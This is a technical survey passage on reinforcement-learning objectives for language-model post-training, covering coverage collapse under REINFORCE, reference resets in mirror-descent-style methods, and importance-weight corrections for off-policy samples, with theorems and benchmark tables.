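The mean-reward method clearly beat GRPO on both models, but it only tied with GSPO on the larger one. On the smaller model, the plain policy gradient came within about a point of the mean-reward method. GRPO's low score there may therefore come more from taking 16 gradient steps on samples from an older policy than from its distance from the natural gradient. The mean-reward method's main advantage over the plain gradient was speed, since generating responses in large batches made training about 4.6 times faster. Scores on the smaller model went from 19.6 to 17.6 and back to 19.6 as η fell from 200 to 100 to 50, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

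The version that estimated log Zₜ from the group was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much smaller η. In theory, it is the more faithful approximation because the exact mirror-descent step minimizes its loss when log Zₜ is known, but the less faithful approximation worked better with 16 responses per prompt.

### What each method keeps

No single method has replaced the others. Huang and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the training recipes of leading open models show little consensus even on which objective to optimise. They cite recipes from 2025, including DeepSeek's GRPO, Qwen's GSPO and Kimi's squared loss.

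The last column of the table gives the policy from which each method measures its steps. In the ideal update, this is always the latest policy. PPO, GRPO and the squared-loss methods use the policy that sampled the batch, which changes with each new batch. GRPO's additional KL penalty uses a reference policy that stays fixed unless the training recipe resets it.

| Method | Source of the values | What limits the step | Fisher matrix | Where steps start |
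|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient with a critic | fitted Q-function | KL penalty | exact, or implied by the exponential update | latest policy |
| TRPO | rewards from rollouts | limit on the average KL divergence | yes, through products with vectors | latest policy |
| PPO | rewards and a fitted value function | clipping of each token's ratio | no | sampling policy |
| GRPO | rewards relative to a group | clipping, plus a KL penalty to a reference | no | sampling policy for clipping, separate reference for the penalty |
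| Kimi's method | rewards minus the group's mean | squared log-ratio, equivalent to KL and chi-squared penalties | implied, if training minimises the loss | sampling policy |
| REBEL | reward differences within pairs | squared difference of log-ratios, equivalent to a KL penalty | implied, if training minimises the loss | sampling policy |

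## Why training can lose the base model's correct answers, and what resetting the reference guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can need exponentially many gradient steps even when the base model gives the best response to a prompt one time in six. Best-of-N sampling from the same model would find that response in six attempts on average. Training first makes the best response extremely unlikely while the expected reward keeps rising, and then takes a very long time to recover it. They call this loss of the best response *coverage collapse*. Their proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can be the cause.

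### How a common response crowds out a better one

With one softmax parameter per response, a REINFORCE step adds

α π(y) (r(y) − J)

to the parameter of response y, where α is the learning rate and J is the current expected reward. The response's own probability π(y) multiplies the change. A common response with a good reward can therefore gain faster than a rare response with a slightly better one.

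An example with three responses shows the effect. Their rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0, and the base model gives them probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. With α = 1, the first step raises the best response's parameter by 0.1 × 0.207 ≈ 0.02 and the second-best's by 0.7 × 0.197 ≈ 0.14. The table shows the rest of the run, with the later steps treated as a continuous process.

| Step | Best response | Second-best response | Bad response | Expected reward |
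|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.793 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 74.7% | 15.9% | 0.834 |
| about 120 | 2.3% | 97.2% | 0.5% | 0.986 |
| about 4,000 | 0.75% | 99.2% | 0.02% | 0.990 |
| about 15,000 | 10% | 90% | almost 0 | 0.991 |

The best response becomes 13 times less likely, although the expected reward never falls. By then the bad response has almost disappeared, and only the reward difference of 0.01 still raises the best response's probability. Each gradient update multiplies that difference by the best response's small probability, so getting back to 10% takes about 11,000 more steps. Recovery would be less reliable with sampled gradients, because a batch of 64 responses almost always contains the best one at the start but only about 38% of the time at the low point.

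This example illustrates only the mechanism, because its delay is not exponential. If the reward difference is ten times smaller, the low point is about ten times lower and the recovery takes about a hundred times as long.

### The lower bound

Huang and colleagues get an exponential delay by using many bad responses instead of one. For a target gap ε of at most 1/64, the best response has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/6, so the response coverage C is 6. A second response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a base probability of 1/3. About 1/ε bad responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining probability of 1/2.

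Each bad response is so rare that its parameter barely moves, so the bad responses lose probability almost entirely because the parameters of the two good responses rise. The second-best response's parameter rises faster. If the two good responses had equal rewards and there were infinitely many bad ones, the best response would start one third as likely as all the bad responses together and could never become more than two thirds as likely. As training drives the probability of the bad responses toward zero, the probability of the best response also falls toward zero.

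The reward difference of 3ε slowly counteracts this. Each time the bad responses' share falls by a factor of e, the best response gains on them by an amount of order ε. The total gain becomes substantial only after on the order of 1/ε such falls, and by then the best response's probability is exponentially small.

The theorem covers REINFORCE with any fixed learning rate up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. If the gap is at most ε from step T onwards, then at some earlier step the best response had a probability of order exp(−1/(4√ε)), and

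T ≥ exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)

Without a KL penalty, the bound is stronger: T ≥ 2 exp(1/(16ε)) / (315α). The table gives both for α = 0.2.

| Target gap ε | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

The bounds are almost uninformative at a target gap of 1%, and they become enormous only for gaps that few laboratories would notice. A policy that always gives the second-best response is already within 3ε of the optimum, so at ε = 0.001 the delay of 10²⁵ steps is in raising expected reward from 0.997 to 0.999. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for REINFORCE that is polynomial in C and 1/ε, but it does not show that ordinary runs lose much reward this way.

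The construction also depends on partial credit. If every reward is 1 or 0 and each response has its own parameter, an exact REINFORCE step without a KL penalty raises the parameter of every correct response and lowers that of every incorrect one, so the success rate can't fall. With such rewards, collapse would need another cause, such as sampling noise or parameters shared across prompts, as in the earlier example with the answers "yes" and "no". Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist under such complications, but their theorem does not cover them.

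### Why a penalty towards the base model does not prevent it

A KL penalty towards the base model π₀ discourages large changes from π₀, but if it is too strong, it also prevents training from shifting enough probability to the best response. The policy that maximises J(π) − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀) is proportional to π₀ exp(ηr). In the lower-bound example, the best response starts half as likely as the second-best, and at this optimum it is ½ exp(3εη) times as likely. A gap of at most ε requires exp(3εη) to be at least 4, so η must be at least 0.46/ε. For ε = 0.01, this means η ≥ 46 and a penalty coefficient 1/η of at most 0.022.

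With η = 1, the penalty is much stronger, but the optimal policy under it gives the best response only 25% of the time and has a gap of 0.29.

A weak penalty acts too late because the correction it applies to a response grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has fallen. After a fall by a factor of e^L, the accumulated correction is of order εL², which becomes substantial at about L = 1/√ε. The penalty therefore changes the exponent from 1/ε to 1/√ε but does not make the delay polynomial.

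### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong but move the policy it refers to. They call the method *approximate policy mirror descent*. Starting from the base model, each round has two steps:

1. Make the latest policy πₜ the new reference.
2. Train until the policy approximately maximises J(π) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ), and call the result πₜ₊₁.

Solving each round exactly gives the whole-response mirror-descent step, in which the new policy is proportional to πₜ exp(ηr). After t exact rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(tηr), which is also the optimum under a fixed reference with a penalty t times weaker. Resets therefore leave this optimum unchanged and affect only the path that gradient steps take to it.

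An exact step never makes the set of optimal responses less likely. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr), then normalises by dividing by the average factor. Optimal responses get the largest factor, which is never below the average. In the three-response example with η = 1, an exact step raises the probability of the best response from 10% to 11.5%, while the first REINFORCE step lowered it to 9.5%.

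Gradient steps within a round begin in the same unhelpful way as REINFORCE, with the common response gaining probability fastest. But each response has a target for how much its log-probability should change, and the common response soon approaches its target. The penalty then holds it there while the rarer, better response continues toward its own target.

The KL penalty affects training only if the policy takes several gradient steps between resets. At the start of each round, the policy equals its reference, so the penalty has zero gradient. Resetting after every gradient step would therefore amount to REINFORCE with no penalty.

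### How accurate each round must be

Their Theorem 3.1 allows for error in every round. Suppose that in each of T rounds

KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ exact solution) ≤ 1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

where C is the base model's response coverage. Then the final policy's gap is at most

log(2C) / (ηT)

which is nearly the rate of exact mirror descent. For most prompts, every policy in the run also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. "Most" means a fraction of at least 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)), which is only 79% for T = 100.

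The factor of C in the tolerance comes from rare responses. If the exact solution gives the optimal responses a total probability of p, a policy that drops them entirely can have a KL divergence of only about p from that solution. An error as large as 1/C could therefore erase every optimal response to a typical prompt. The factor of T² comes from errors accumulating over T rounds. In each round, the square root of the optimal responses' probability can fall by at most the square root of that round's KL error, and the total drop must stay below about half of the starting value.

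The requirement is very strict. With C = 1,000, η = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the theorem requires 77 rounds, each with an error below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. On the problem the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, leaving the policy unchanged in the first round would give an error of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, 1.5 million times the tolerance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate run may still reach the target gap.

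An extension of the theorem is less sensitive to a single very hard prompt because it compares the trained policy with a policy other than the optimal one. Best-of-64 sampling from the base model is one such policy, with a coverage coefficient of at most 64. Matching it within ε takes log(128)/(ηε) rounds, or 49 for η = 1 and ε = 0.1, and the tolerance depends on 64 instead of C.

### PPO with and without clipping

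Theorem 3.1 does not show how a real algorithm would meet the tolerance. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm *coverage-preserving* if the numbers of gradient steps and samples it needs to reach any gap ε are polynomial in C, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class. They prove that simplified versions of several methods have this property.

Their first version of PPO has no clipping. Each round samples a batch from πₜ, takes K gradient steps on it with importance ratios, and includes the KL penalty towards πₜ. The proof assumes *softmax-linear policies*, another name for log-linear ones: π(y | x) is proportional to exp(φ(x, y) · θ), with fixed features φ and d trainable weights θ. The reward must be a linear function of the same features, r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ*. Let B be the largest length of any feature vector times the length of θ*. With η = 1/B, the algorithm needs, up to logarithms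 and constants,

C B³ / ε³

gradient steps, and about d times as many samples.

The formula multiplies the number of rounds, about B/ε, by the number of gradient steps each round needs to reach the required accuracy, about CB²/ε². For C = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives a million steps, ignoring constants. The constants are enormous. The proof bounds the error after K steps by 190e⁹/K plus a sampling term, so meeting the tolerance of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ gradient steps per round.

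In this proof, the KL penalty makes the optimisation easier. The objective is not concave, so the gradient can be almost zero at a policy that is still far from the best solution. This happens when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are likely under that solution. The strong penalty keeps the probability ratio between each round's solution and every intermediate policy below e⁴, about 55. With this bound, a small gradient implies that the policy is close to the solution.

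This benefit does not depend on importance ratios. An on-policy variant draws a fresh batch from the current policy for each gradient step, so it has no ratios. The same argument still requires a strong penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round.

Clipping has a different job. The second version of PPO clips the importance ratios, and its proof works for any finite class of policies that contains the exact solution of every round. If rewards lie between −R and R and η = 1/R, the number of samples is of order

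C R³ log|Π| / ε³

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Without clipping, one response with a very large ratio could dominate the batch. Clipping limits each response's contribution to the estimated reward, so the necessary batch size depends on the clipping range and not on how large the ratios become.

This second result assumes that some optimiser nearly solves each round, and it does not bound the number of gradient steps. Nearly solving a round could be hard, since clipping adds kinks to the objective. For softmax-linear policies, the strong penalty already bounds the ratios, so clipping with a wide enough range never takes effect and brings no theoretical benefit. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

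The proof uses a clipping range of e⁻² to e² (0.14 to 7.4), the narrowest range guaranteed to leave the exact solution unclipped. The same argument would justify an upper limit of 1.2 only if η were 0.09/R, which would make the penalty 11 times stronger. These limits apply to whole responses, not to single tokens as in ordinary PPO.

### The squared-loss methods

Kimi's method and REBEL compute log-probability ratios relative to the latest policy, so they reset the reference without an explicit KL penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that several variants preserve coverage for softmax-linear policies. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its first row repeats PPO for comparison.

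| Variant | Step size η | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | 1/B | CB³/ε³ | dCB³/ε³ |
| Kimi's loss, mean reward as baseline | √ε/(C^(1/4) B^(3/2)) | C^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | d times the gradient steps |
| Kimi's loss, estimated log Zₜ | order 1/B | CB³/ε³ | dC^(3/2) B⁴/ε⁴ |
| REBEL with both responses from the latest policy | log(2C)/(2B) | CB³/ε³ | CB³/ε³ |

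The mean-reward baseline adds a factor of about 1/√ε to the bound because it biases the solution towards the reference. The convergence proof needs a small η to shrink this bias, so each round makes less progress and training takes more rounds. But the baseline also makes the loss convex in θ everywhere, whereas PPO's objective is well behaved only near the reference.

Estimating log Zₜ from samples allows a larger η but needs on the order of √C/ε responses per prompt when B is 1, or about 300 for C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Xu and colleagues found this version unstable with 16 responses per prompt, which fits the theory. Their successful runs with the mean-reward baseline fit it less well, because they used η from 50 to 200, while the theorem sets it to about 0.06 for the same C and ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

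REBEL has the cleanest guarantee and needs no estimate of log Zₜ. The exact mirror-descent step has zero loss on every batch, and the number of samples REBEL needs depends on the number of features only through a logarithm.

These guarantees hold only when the log-ratio uses the latest policy as its reference. They do not apply to A\*-PO, which uses the base policy instead, or to the online version of DPO (direct preference optimisation), which samples new pairs from the current policy but still measures ratios from the base model. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO is prone to coverage collapse because its solution matches that of the penalised objective with a fixed reference, though their lower bound covers only REINFORCE.

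### How much the assumptions leave out

The linear-reward assumption is the most demanding. It holds if and only if the policy class can represent the exact mirror-descent step, up to a constant for each prompt. For a mathematics problem, it means that a weighted sum of the base model's fixed features separates every correct response from every incorrect one, so a linear classifier on those features could replace the checker. Real training also changes the features, which may make the assumption less necessary, but the theorems do not cover that case.

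B also depends on the features. It is 1 if a single feature records whether a response is correct, but if each response has its own feature, it is the square root of the number of correct responses. With a million correct responses, counting each wording separately, B would be 1,000 and B³ would be a billion.

Treating a whole response as one action also hides difficulties. Huang and colleagues note that probability ratios over complete responses can be large and that responses vary in length. They leave tasks with several rounds of interaction to future work.

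Unlike ordinary PPO and GRPO, the PPO variants use raw rewards without subtracting a baseline. Subtracting a baseline can turn a positive reward into a negative advantage, which changes which clipping limit applies and may change the best policy. The proofs also don't cover GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation or its separate ratio for each token.

Common recipes also depart from the method in how they run each round. According to Huang and colleagues, they often take only one to four gradient steps per batch, and many use a fixed reference or no KL penalty. Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty together with the clipping range, batch size and number of gradient steps.

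### A numerical example

Huang and colleagues ran their own experiment in a small simulation with exact gradients rather than on a language model. The simulation has one prompt and 102 responses. The best response has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/16, the second-best has a reward of 0.8 and a base probability of 1/3, and 100 bad responses share the remaining probability. They widened the reward difference and lowered the best response's starting probability to make the collapse easier to see.

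| Method | η | Steps to an expected reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a fixed reference | 23.6 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 0.78 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 0.78 | 520 |

REINFORCE plateaued for a long time while the best response was rare. With resets, the best response became steadily more likely. The comparison looks fair to the fixed-reference method, since Huang and colleagues chose nearly the strongest penalty that still let the optimal policy meet the target, and used the learning rate that gave the fastest improvement in trial runs.

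Resetting the reference every ten steps was the fastest of the five intervals tested, which ranged from one step to 100. So solving each round more accurately was not worth the extra steps here, even though the theorem requires high accuracy.

### Resets in language-model training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known use of resets, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), in 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training with checkable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and resets the optimiser's state.

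*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports similar trouble in long runs. When one run continued with unchanged settings, validation scores on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped suddenly. In other cases, progress levelled off and the KL divergence from the reference jumped. Resetting the reference and the optimiser restored stability and allowed further training. Because both were reset at once, it is unclear how much the new reference contributed.

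ProRL's explanation also differs from coverage collapse, since it holds that the fixed penalty has become too strong for the model to keep improving, whereas the penalty in the lower bound is too weak to stop the best response from disappearing. Resets address both problems, so their success doesn't show that coverage collapse was the cause.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. One group of runs reset the reference repeatedly, while another kept the original reference but divided the penalty's strength by i in iteration i. The two methods would produce the same policies if every iteration reached its optimum. The weakening penalty clearly improved on a constant one but did not match resets. This supports the idea that the result depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum it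 aims for. More training steps between resets also gave a better trade-off between true reward and KL divergence, unlike in the small simulation.

However, these experiments used a learned reward model, and the paper says resets help by keeping the policy in the region where that model had already led to good responses. This explanation doesn't apply when a program checks the answers, because the program's accuracy isn't limited to such a region.

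Huang and colleagues list other recipes that update the reference, including DeepSeek-R1 and both Kimi models. But they also cite DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two successful recipes for training reasoning models without a KL penalty. Resets are therefore not necessary for good results, at least on the tasks and training lengths in those projects.

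## Training on samples from an out-of-date policy

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy π, but training batches come from a slightly different sampling policy σ. The gap between π and σ changes with every update and every new batch, unlike KL(μ‖π₀), which is fixed for the whole run.

### Where the gap comes from

Responses vary greatly in length, so small batches leave many processors idle while the longest responses finish. Laboratories therefore generate large batches and split each one among several updates. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) splits each batch among 16 updates in its experiments, so the last update uses samples from a policy that is 15 updates old. Systems that generate and train at the same time add further delay between generating a sample and training on it.

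The program that generates text and the program that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same tokens even when they load identical parameters, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that in an ordinary model these differences are small and look like rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a tiny difference can change which ones a token passes through. The two programs' probabilities for a token then occasionally differ sharply.

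### The exact correction

Suppose we want the average of some quantity f(y) under π but have only responses from σ. Multiplying and dividing by σ(y | x) gives

average of f(y) under π = Σ_y σ(y | x) × [π(y | x)/σ(y | x)] × f(y) = average of w(y) f(y) under σ

where w(y) = π(y | x)/σ(y | x). This is *importance sampling*. It is exact as long as σ gives a positive probability to everything π can write. The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios:

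w(y) = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_H, with uₕ = π(yₕ | sₕ₋₁)/σ(yₕ | sₕ₋₁)

If f(y) is the reward times ∇log π(y | x), the weighted average is the exact policy gradient. Lei and colleagues prove that the term for token h needs only the product u₁ × … × uₕ, the *prefix importance ratio*, if the token's advantage under π is known. In practice, the final reward is used in place of that advantage, and it depends on later tokens that were sampled from σ rather than π. Correcting for this as well requires the later ratios.

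Products of thousands of ratios are unstable. A 5,000-token response with a ratio of 1.001 at every token has a product of about 148, while one with a ratio of 0.999 at every token has a product of about 0.007. The first response would count about 22,000 times as much as the second, although no token's probability has changed by more than 0.1%.

In every state, the ratios average 1 over tokens sampled from σ, so the weights also average 1, but they can vary widely. Suppose each ratio is 1 + s or 1 − s with equal probability, independently of the others. The average squared weight is then (1 + s²)^H. For H = 5,000 tokens, this is 7.4 with s = 0.02 and about 260,000 with s = 0.05. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of samples by this figure to estimate how many on-policy samples would be equally informative. A batch of 1,024 responses is equivalent to about 140 on-policy samples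 in the first case and less than one in the second. In the second case, a typical response has a weight of about 0.002, and a few extremely rare responses account for most of the average. This exponential growth with response length is known as the *curse of horizon*.

### What per-token ratios leave out

Before clipping, PPO and GRPO weight each token's gradient by that token's ratio uₕ. This corrects for how likely π is to choose the next token given the text so far, but not for how often π would have generated that text.

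For example, suppose σ begins half its solutions with algebra and half with a diagram, while π begins 90% with algebra and 10% with a diagram. If nothing else has changed, every later token has a ratio of 1, so the two kinds of solution get equal weight after the opening, even though π now rarely writes the diagram kind. The exact weights would be 1.8 for algebra and 0.2 for diagrams.

Qi and colleagues derive the resulting error exactly. Per-token weighting corresponds to estimating the gain J(π) − J(σ) by the average of r(y) × Σₕ (uₕ − 1) over σ's responses. The estimate exceeds the true gain by

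average under σ of r(y) × Σₕ (uₕ − 1)(1 − uₕ₊₁ × … × u_H)

A change at one token therefore causes an error only in combination with changes at later tokens. A response of H tokens has about H²/2 pairs of tokens, so the bound on the error, 2H(H − 1)D², grows with the square of the length. Here D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only linearly and equals four times the sum of the distances along an average response from σ. They recommend it for long responses, and it can stay small even when the policies differ greatly in rare states. But it only limits how much worse the new policy can be. It can never guarantee an improvement, because the estimated gain is at most twice that sum, which is half the bound.

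*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves bounds that grow like H^(3/2) and H instead of H². Lengthening a response from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies these bounds by about 32 and 10, compared with 100 for the quadratic bound. They still depend on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping tokens one at a time cannot control, so the paper's method drops the whole response if any token's divergence exceeds a limit. Because an early change affects more of the remaining text, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits for early tokens and also limits the accumulated drift of each prefix.

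### Updates that need no weights

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study when an update can use another policy's samples and still have the right optimum. They consider updates of the form

average under σ of ω(y) × (R(y) − b(x)) × ∇log π(y | x)

The weight ω may depend on the whole response and the current policy, and the baseline b may depend on the prompt and the policy. R(y) is either the plain reward or the penalised return, r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is the reference policy. An update is *consistent* if it is zero at the optimal policy π*. This is a weaker condition than following the true gradient, because at other policies the update may point in a different direction.

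Cao and colleagues prove that a consistent update must have one of two properties at π*. Either its weights are proportional to the full product π*(y | x)/σ(y | x), or it uses the penalised return with a baseline equal to the *optimal soft value*

V*(x) = β log(average of exp(r(x, y)/β), with y drawn from π_ref)

This is the best achievable value of the reward minus the KL penalty on prompt x.

The proof follows the update down the tree of possible responses. Call σ(y | x) ω(y) (R(y) − b(x)) the *push* on response y. At a stationary point, the total push on all continuations of a prefix must divide among the next tokens in proportion to π*. Otherwise some token's parameter would still change. Applying this at each token in turn shows that the push on a whole response is proportional to π*(y | x), so

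ω(y) (R(y) − b(x)) is proportional to π*(y | x)/σ(y | x)

Without a KL penalty, responses differ in reward, so their advantages R(y) − b(x) cannot all be zero. Wherever the reward differs from the baseline, the importance weight must equal the full probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy. With the penalty, the optimal policy π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and substituting it into the penalised return gives V*(x) for every response. If the baseline b(x) is also V*(x), every advantage is zero, so their average is zero whichever policy generated the samples. With any other baseline, the advantages all have the same nonzero value, and the weights must again equal the full ratio.

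For the problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts, β = 0.1 gives a V* of 0.314, and π* succeeds 95.7% of the time. A correct response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.686, because π* makes it about 960 times likelier than the reference does. An incorrect response has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.314, because π* makes it 23 times less likely. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives 0.314 in both cases, which equals V*.

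V* need not be known in advance, because the penalised returns are all equal at π*, so their group mean is V*. A GRPO-like update that uses this mean as its baseline is therefore consistent without importance weights. The group mean must include the penalty. Kimi's method subtracts only the mean reward, so its solution differs from the exact mirror-descent step.

An inconsistent update can fail in the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0. If training keeps reusing the base policy's samples without weights or a penalty, every step repeats the first REINFORCE step, which raises the second-best response's parameter almost seven times as much as the best one's. The policy therefore ends up always giving the second-best response. On-policy REINFORCE eventually recovers from the same first step because its increments change with the policy.

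Inconsistency is not always harmful. If rewards are 1 or 0 and each response has its own parameter, the same procedure raises the parameter of every correct response and lowers that of every incorrect one, so the success rate still approaches 100%. The optimal policy fails the test for a stationary point only because the parameters keep growing.

The result for the KL penalty also requires deterministic transitions. If a model calls a search engine whose results vary, the penalised return at π* is no longer the same for every response.

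### The guarantee still depends on coverage

The unweighted update with the group-mean baseline is gradient descent on the variance of the penalised return among responses to the same prompt. Cao and colleagues bound the gap of the policy that minimises this variance on a finite data set of n prompts, each with at least two responses. For a total reward of at most 1, the proof gives a gap in the penalised objective of order

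(1 + B) √((1 + C) log(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The paper has H + B in place of 1 + B because it allows a reward of 1 at every token.) |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include π*, and B is the largest value of β |log(π/π_ref)| for any of them on any response. C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over all candidate policies, of the sum over positions of the chi-squared divergence between that policy's states and actions and σ's.

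In text generation, a state contains everything written so far, so the chi-squared divergence at position h equals the variance of the prefix importance ratio. The update no longer uses the importance weights, but the guarantee still depends on their variance. For the independent ratios above and 5,000 tokens, C is about 11,000 with s = 0.02 and 106 million with s = 0.05.

The data must also cover every candidate policy, including bad ones. Otherwise, a candidate could have nearly constant returns on σ's responses but put most of its probability on text that σ never writes, and the mistake would not show up in the data. If σ is uniform on the hidden-string problem, a candidate that always writes one particular string gives C = 2,036 for ten symbols and about two billion for 30. For nearly any text, a language model can represent a policy that almost always writes it, so the condition is realistic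 only if training stays close to σ.

Cao and colleagues weaken this requirement by lowering the baseline by a constant of order 1/√n. This amounts to adding some imitation of σ's responses, which discourages the policy from moving to text the data do not cover. The guarantee then requires the data to cover only the policy that the result is compared with, but it also requires the policy class to contain certain mixtures of its members.

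### Capping the weights

In practice, most methods limit the size of the weights and accept some bias. Even the weights for single tokens can need limiting. Yu and colleagues compared the trainer's probabilities with the generator's on a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. A few tokens had huge ratios, which made the bound on the gradient's mean squared error with exact per-token ratios more than 20 times larger than the corresponding variance bound without ratios.

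A fixed cap on the ratio mostly affects unlikely tokens. If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the generator's, the ratio is 1.9 when the trainer's probability p is 0.1 but only 1.01 when p is 0.99. Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), which limits the disagreement in odds to a factor of 1 + λ for every p. A theorem bounds the error of the resulting estimate, but a fixed cap has a similar bound, so the case for the new cap is empirical. In training runs on three mixture-of-experts models, the new cap gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks. The method needs a minimum cap width for tokens with probabilities near 1. Without it, rounding error triggered the cap, and the average score in one comparison fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

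Lei and colleagues add information about the prefix with MinPRO, which weights token h by uₕ times the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. If one earlier token has become half as likely and nothing else has changed, the smallest ratio equals the exact prefix ratio of 0.5. If two earlier tokens have each become half as likely, the exact prefix ratio is 0.25, but MinPRO still uses 0.5. The minimum can't explode because it never rises as a response gets longer, but it can fall, so later tokens still tend to get less weight.

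In the test, each batch was delayed by n rounds of 16 updates. The table gives Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks. CISPO caps each token's ratio without dropping its gradient, and M2PO is a clipping method for old samples.

| Method | Samples 0–15 updates old | 32–47 updates old | 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
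| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

MinPRO still scored 57.2 when trained on samples 256 to 271 updates old. The large drops for GRPO and GSPO are convincing. The differences of about a point between the best methods are less convincing, because Lei and colleagues report one score per setting and chose each run's checkpoint by its performance on the same benchmarks.

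They also tried the cumulative product, which is the exact weight according to their theorem, on the oldest samples in the table. With the same cap as MinPRO, it scored 52.7, below the 56.6 for CISPO, whose weight does not account for the prefix.

### Limiting the drift itself

Another approach keeps π close enough to σ that the missing weights matter little. PPO's clipping is meant to do this, but it blocks large relative changes to the probabilities of rare tokens while allowing large shifts of probability among common ones. Qi and colleagues replace it with DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), which blocks a token's gradient only if the measured divergence already exceeds a threshold and the gradient would move the token's probability further from σ's. The simplest version measures |π − σ| for the sampled token, with a threshold of 0.15 or 0.2.

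In the earlier comparison, the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is then well within the limit, while the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 exceeds a threshold of 0.15 but not one of 0.2. Like PPO's clipping, this version doesn't detect probability moving between unsampled tokens. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens reduces this problem, but it performed about equally well in training.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO nearly reached that level. Methods with per-token ratios but no limit on drift collapsed, even at very low learning rates, and capping the ratios at 3 made them collapse sooner. Yu and colleagues had success with caps, but they capped only the disagreement between the two programs and kept PPO's clipping for the rest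 of the change, which may explain the different result.

Training also collapsed when the limit was measured from the trainer's recomputed probabilities for the old parameters instead of the probabilities that actually generated the text. Many open-source implementations use the recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues estimate that measuring from σ directly saves about 25% of the training compute by avoiding the recomputation.

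Very few updates caused the collapses. Qi and colleagues started from the unstable method without a limit and blocked only the updates on below-average responses where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training while blocking at most 0.5% of updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 blocked too few updates to stabilise it. In larger runs with five model configurations, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and CISPO and ended with better scores. The quadratic bound motivates DPPO but does not guarantee these results, because DPPO does not enforce a limit in every state.

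Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, compared several measures of policy divergence under one GRPO variant. Their preferred limit is u − 1 − log u ≤ δ for each sampled token, which uses a common single-sample estimate of the KL divergence. They prove that this is the same as clipping the ratio u to an asymmetric range, which is 0.671 to 1.422 for δ = 0.07.

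The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions for Qwen3-1.7B, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Limit on each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | 19.8 ± 0.1 |
| Symmetric ratio range, best of five widths | 22.6 ± 0.6 |
| u − 1 − log u, δ = 0.07 | 23.4 ± 1.0 |
| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, δ = 0.07 | 19.1 ± 0.7 |

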